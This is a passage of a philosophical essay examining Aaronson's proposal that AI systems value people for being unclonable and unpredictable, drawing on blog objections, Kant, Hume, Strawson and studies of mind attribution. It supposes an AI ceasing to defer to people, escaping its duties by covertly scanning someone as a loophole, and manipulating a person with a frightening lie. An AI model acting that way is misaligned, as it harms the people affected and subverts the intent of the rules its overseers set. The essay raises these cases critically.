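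Predictable people lose nothing under Aaronson's proposal. A system that predicts Ana's door correctly on 97% of mornings has not copied her brain, and may be no closer to doing so than it is to copying Ben's. The digital twins described earlier, which captured only a small part of what distinguishes one person from another, are even further from copying a brain. Aaronson's view would put people at a disadvantage only if a machine could reproduce them, and that would probably affect everyone at once.

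### Bacteria, lava lamps and violins

Ben Standeven, a reader of Aaronson's blog, objected that the proposal would teach AIs to value bacteria and quantum computers as much as people, since nobody can perfectly copy those either. Aaronson replied that a mind needs both intelligence and unclonability, and that the two must be hard to separate, or "well-marbled". An AI that took some of its input from a lava lamp would not qualify, because it would behave just as intelligently with the lamp unplugged.

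Adding intelligence as a criterion explains why people matter more than bacteria, but unclonability then explains less of people's moral worth. An objective that scored intelligence by degree could rank people by it, so a designer would have to treat intelligence as a threshold.

Another reader, Signer, returned to the lava lamp and argued that if a person can lose a few neurons and remain the same person, a copy that gets a few neurons wrong should be good enough too. Aaronson answered that a thing can survive small changes and still be impossible to reproduce. If nobody today can make a violin that sounds like a Stradivarius, for example, a scratched Stradivarius is still precious and still can't be reproduced. Signer replied that a copier would then only need to be accurate to the level of a scratch.

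The violin example shows that Aaronson's position is consistent. But the no-cloning theorem forbids only perfect copies, so if an imperfect copy would still be Ana, the theorem doesn't rule out copying her. Any obstacle to making an adequate copy would then come from facts about brains or engineering.

### Kosoy's changeling

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy raised a more basic objection in the comments on a later post, *My podcast with Dan Faggella*. She said that she decides what to do by working out which plan best serves her goals, so her choices are largely predictable. She argued that someone whose decisions came from arbitrary quantum information would hardly be an agent. Aaronson answered that reasons often support more than one option, and that the act of choosing may create a disposition that wasn't there before. Kosoy asked why he should still make unpredictability a condition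 of being special if so much of human choice follows from reasons.

Kosoy also argues that we recognise people as people by how they behave, and did so long before anyone had heard of quantum mechanics. She imagines an evil scientist who steals a baby, Alice, replaces the unknown quantum state in her brain with one he has prepared, and returns her. Alice grows up, becomes a computer scientist, marries Bob and has three children. The scientist's records would allow him to make another Alice. Kosoy asks whether Bob should stop loving Alice if he finds out, and whether Alice would become conscious if an explosion destroyed the records.

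Aaronson concedes that quantum effects in the brain can't make a moral difference by themselves, but he thinks they matter because of what they prevent, such as copying a person. He imagines a warehouse with a thousand identical copies of someone we love, where the owner shoots a few and offers to print replacements. He takes it as obvious that we would feel differently about these copies than about a person we had believed was unique. He thinks we might cry over the last copy but would learn to live with losing the others.

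That is probably a fair prediction of how a lot of people would feel, at least after a while, but it is weaker as a claim about how they should treat the copies. Kosoy pointed out that being able to rewind someone doesn't make it right to do so against her wishes. Another reader compared shooting a copy to assaulting someone and then erasing her memory of it.

### If brains turn out to be copyable

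Aaronson says he would change his view, "without apology", if the evidence went against it. A philosopher can do that easily, but an AI trained on the view might change its behaviour too, with more serious results. If neuroscientists showed that a scan of neurons and their connections captured everything important about a person, the AI would learn that people are as copyable as it is, and would lose its reason for deferring to them.

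The AI might not have to wait for the neuroscientists. The commandment forbids turning people into digital versions against their will, but it does not clearly cover making a backup and leaving the original in place. An AI that found its duties to Ana inconvenient could try to escape them by scanning her in her sleep, since she would then have more than one chance.

The proposal combines a claim about how much is lost when someone dies with a claim about whose wishes count. A good backup could well affect how much is lost. Kosoy compares restoring a copy to amnesia. If Ana's backup was ten years old, using it would wipe out ten years of her life, which is terrible but perhaps not as bad as death. She adds that a memory reset every ten seconds would be far more damaging than one every ten years, so any loss of specialness should come in degrees. But whether Ana's wishes count doesn't depend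 on backups. A copied Ana would still feel pain and have plans, and someone with amnesia still has a say in what happens to her.

### Conduct as calculable as an eclipse

Immanuel Kant denied that being predictable makes a person less free. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he wrote that if we understood deeply enough how a man thinks, and knew every outside influence on him, we could calculate his future conduct as certainly as an eclipse of the sun or moon and still maintain that he was free.

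Kant could say this because he thought that a person's actions, as events in time, follow from earlier causes like everything else we observe. But he also thought that the person as he is in himself stands outside that chain and is responsible for the character his actions show. Many philosophers find this second claim hard to believe, or even to understand. Kant's account of human worth can be held without it, because on that account worth rests on the ability to act on principle, not on unpredictability.

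Kant distinguishes price from dignity in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*. A thing has a price if something equivalent can replace it, and dignity if it is above all price and has no equivalent. He gives skill and hard work a market price, and another kind of price to wit, lively imagination and humour, which please us without meeting a need. But he holds that keeping promises and being kind on principle have inner worth.

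A machine looking for novelty would select for imagination and humour in people, which Kant says have only a price. Keeping promises, which he says has dignity, makes a person easier to predict. If Ana uses the same door because it leads past an elderly neighbour she has promised to check on, her behaviour has low entropy partly because she keeps her promise.

If dignity depends on the capacity to reason about what to do, as Kant's account holds, then infants and people with advanced dementia seem to lack it. Some Kantians reply that dignity belongs to every member of a rational kind, including those who can't reason themselves, and others look for a different basis. A designer who used Kant's idea would have to decide who has dignity, or the AI might protect Ana but neglect infants such as her newborn nephew.

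### A reliable character as a merit

Compatibilists, who hold that people can be free even if earlier causes determine everything they do, go further than Kant. They tend to see a settled character as part of what makes an action someone's own. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume writes that he no more expects an honest, wealthy friend visiting his house to stab him for his silver inkstand than he expects the house to fall down, and this confidence reflects well on the friend. Hume also argued that an act that doesn't come from anything lasting in a person's character earns neither credit nor blame, because we learn nothing about the person from it.

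Susan Wolf, in *Asymmetrical Freedom* (1980), argues that a person who is too good to have acted otherwise still deserves praise. We say that someone "couldn't hurt a fly" as a compliment. If a friend tossed a coin to decide whether to betray you, you would think less of her, even if it came down in your favour.

Robert Kane, an opponent of compatibilism, holds that we can be responsible for acts that our character makes inevitable, but only if we formed that character through earlier choices that nothing determined. On his view, Ana's responsibility depends on how she came to be the way she is. A person who made hard choices at twenty and has been steady since is no less free at fifty than someone who still dithers. So neither compatibilists nor their opponents have any reason to rank Ben's random choice of doors above Ana's habit.

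Predictability isn't always a merit. A prisoner follows a strict timetable, and a woman whose husband controls her money may shop at the same place at the same hour every week. Their regularity is evidence that other people have taken their choices away, which is a reason to help them. An observer who measured only entropy could not tell them from Ana.

### People as things to be managed

The worry about prediction may be less about freedom than about how the predictor comes to see people. In his lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson contrasted two ways of regarding someone. In ordinary life we respond to the goodwill or ill will people show us. If someone treads on my hand, it hurts as much by accident as on purpose, but I resent it only if it was on purpose. Gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings work the same way. In the alternative, which Strawson called the "objective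 attitude", we see the other person as someone to manage, cure or train. We may pity them, or even feel some kinds of love for them, but we don't argue with them in earnest.

We usually take the objective attitude towards very young children, or towards people whose illness prevents ordinary dealings with them. Strawson noticed that we can also take it towards normal adults, to escape the strain of involvement, to help with policy, or out of curiosity. He thought human beings could not keep this up for long, but an AI might be able to.

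In ordinary experience, modelling someone well mostly doesn't lead to this attitude. Couples who have been married for forty years can often finish each other's sentences, and they still quarrel, apologise and feel grateful. A man may know exactly which excuse his brother will give for missing their mother's birthday and resent it more because he has heard it before. The opposite view has some merit, though. A reader of Aaronson's blog recalled the philosopher Alan Watts warning against inquiring too closely into how a loved one's brain works, because once we knew how they would react to everything, they would start to seem like robots.

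Strawson's argument supports this. He denied that accepting determinism would make us give up resentment and gratitude. He said we suspend them because the person couldn't help what happened on that occasion or isn't capable of ordinary relationships. A complete causal explanation of someone's behaviour shows neither.

How the predictor uses the prediction matters more. Suppose a system is trying to get Ana to see a doctor. It might predict that she will go if it tells her what her symptoms could mean, and then tell her. Or it might predict that she will go if it frightens her with a lie, and then do that. The two predictions might be equally accurate, but the first approach gives her a reason she can weigh and reject, while the second manipulates her. A better model of Ana makes both approaches easier and gives the system more ways to manipulate her. So good prediction doesn't by itself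 turn people into objects to be managed, but it removes one practical obstacle to treating them that way, since manipulating people you don't understand tends to fail.

### Whether people see more mind in unpredictable things

People seem to associate having a mind with being surprising. *On seeing human* (2007) proposes that people attribute human characteristics to nonhuman things partly because they want company and partly because they want to understand and explain what those things are doing. If the theory is right about the second motive, people should see more of a mind in something erratic.

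In *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010), Adam Waytz and colleagues described gadgets that worked either predictably or unpredictably, and people attributed significantly more human qualities to the unpredictable ones, as *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* recounts. People also attributed more human qualities to a thing when they were given an incentive to master its behaviour. In a final study, attributing human qualities to something made it seem more predictable and easier to understand.

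That last result suggests that people attribute minds partly to predict behaviour when they have no better way to do so. *Seeing Minds in Others* likewise reports that people explain machines in terms of intentions when they are uncertain, feel a lack of control, or suspect that the behaviour is random. Someone who says that a crashing laptop hates them, for example, hasn't learned anything about the laptop.

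Predictability also plays a part in how people attribute minds. *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds* notes that when people credit an agent with goals, they assume that it is rational, predictable and consistent. This is compatible with the role of surprise if surprise prompts people to look for a mind and some sort of order persuades them that they have found one. An experiment by Elaine Short and colleagues, *No Fair!!* (2010), offers some support for this idea. People played rock-paper-scissors against a robot and attributed more of a mind to it when it cheated. The cheating was unexpected, but it was obviously meant to win the game.

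Most of these experiments involved gadgets and robots, so they provide little direct evidence on whether people see less of a mind in a predictable neighbour. *Two Motivations for Two Dimensions of Mind* (2011) cites evidence that people who want control and predictability see richer minds in other humans too. It also notes that people see more mind in those they like and in members of their own group. *Social Cognition Unbound* adds that seeing something as humanlike affects whether people think it deserves moral care. An AI that learned its values from human judgments might therefore pick up a slight bias against people who seem mechanical.

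A bias against predictable people would be unjustified. The care a person is owed depends largely on what she can feel, and feelings are often predictable. For example, we can predict that almost anyone who touches a hot stove will feel pain and pull away, but that doesn't make the pain matter less.

### Irreplaceable without being unusual

Aaronson's warehouse draws on a real intuition that the people we love are irreplaceable, but their rare qualities don't explain why. If Ana's mother loved her for her dry humour and her apple cake, she ought to be willing to trade her for a neighbour with drier humour and a better cake. She would refuse, and would be insulted by the offer.

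David Velleman, in *Love as a Moral Emotion* (1999), uses Kant's idea of dignity to explain why we refuse to accept a substitute for someone we love. He argues that love is a vivid awareness of the same value in a person that morality tells us to respect in everyone. We love only a few people because we see that value clearly only in some, and because nobody could be so open to everyone. Asking whether another person would do as well treats that value as a price, in Kant's terms. On this account, a thousand people with identical traits would each be irreplaceable, just as parents can truthfully tell each of their children that he or she is special.

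Critics complain that this makes love too impersonal. If what Ana's mother sees in her is something everybody has, it is unclear why she should love Ana in particular. In response, Christopher Grau's *Irreplaceability and Unique Value* (2004) and later work on love give more weight to particular individuals and their history. Suppose a jeweller secretly swapped a widow's wedding ring for an identical one. She would have lost something even if she never found out, because the new ring was not the one she wore at her wedding. Similarly, if Eva matched Ana in every trait, Eva would still not be the child Ana's mother raised.

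Everyone's history makes them unique, whatever their habits. A better model can't erode this uniqueness, since predicting what Ana will do tomorrow doesn't give anyone else her past. But it is a limited basis for moral protection, because the ring is irreplaceable to the widow and to hardly anyone else, and a man with no friends or family might be irreplaceable to nobody. Velleman's version covers him, because the value is there whether or not anyone has noticed it.

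Irreplaceability rules out counting a substitute as full compensation for a loss, as happened when the diversity score rose after Eva was exchanged for a more distinctive newcomer. But it doesn't settle every choice. The widow should still give up her ring to save a stranger's finger, and a doctor with one dose and two patients can't choose between them on the grounds that both are irreplaceable.

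It also leads to a different conclusion about the warehouse. On Grau's view, the person who shared Aaronson's life doesn't become a spare when he learns that there are others like her, because none of them shared it. On Velleman's view, the others aren't spares either. As another of the blog's readers noted, the copies would begin to diverge as soon as they looked at the warehouse from different places. Each would then have her own life to lose, even though a machine could at first predict almost everything she would do by watching the copy beside her.
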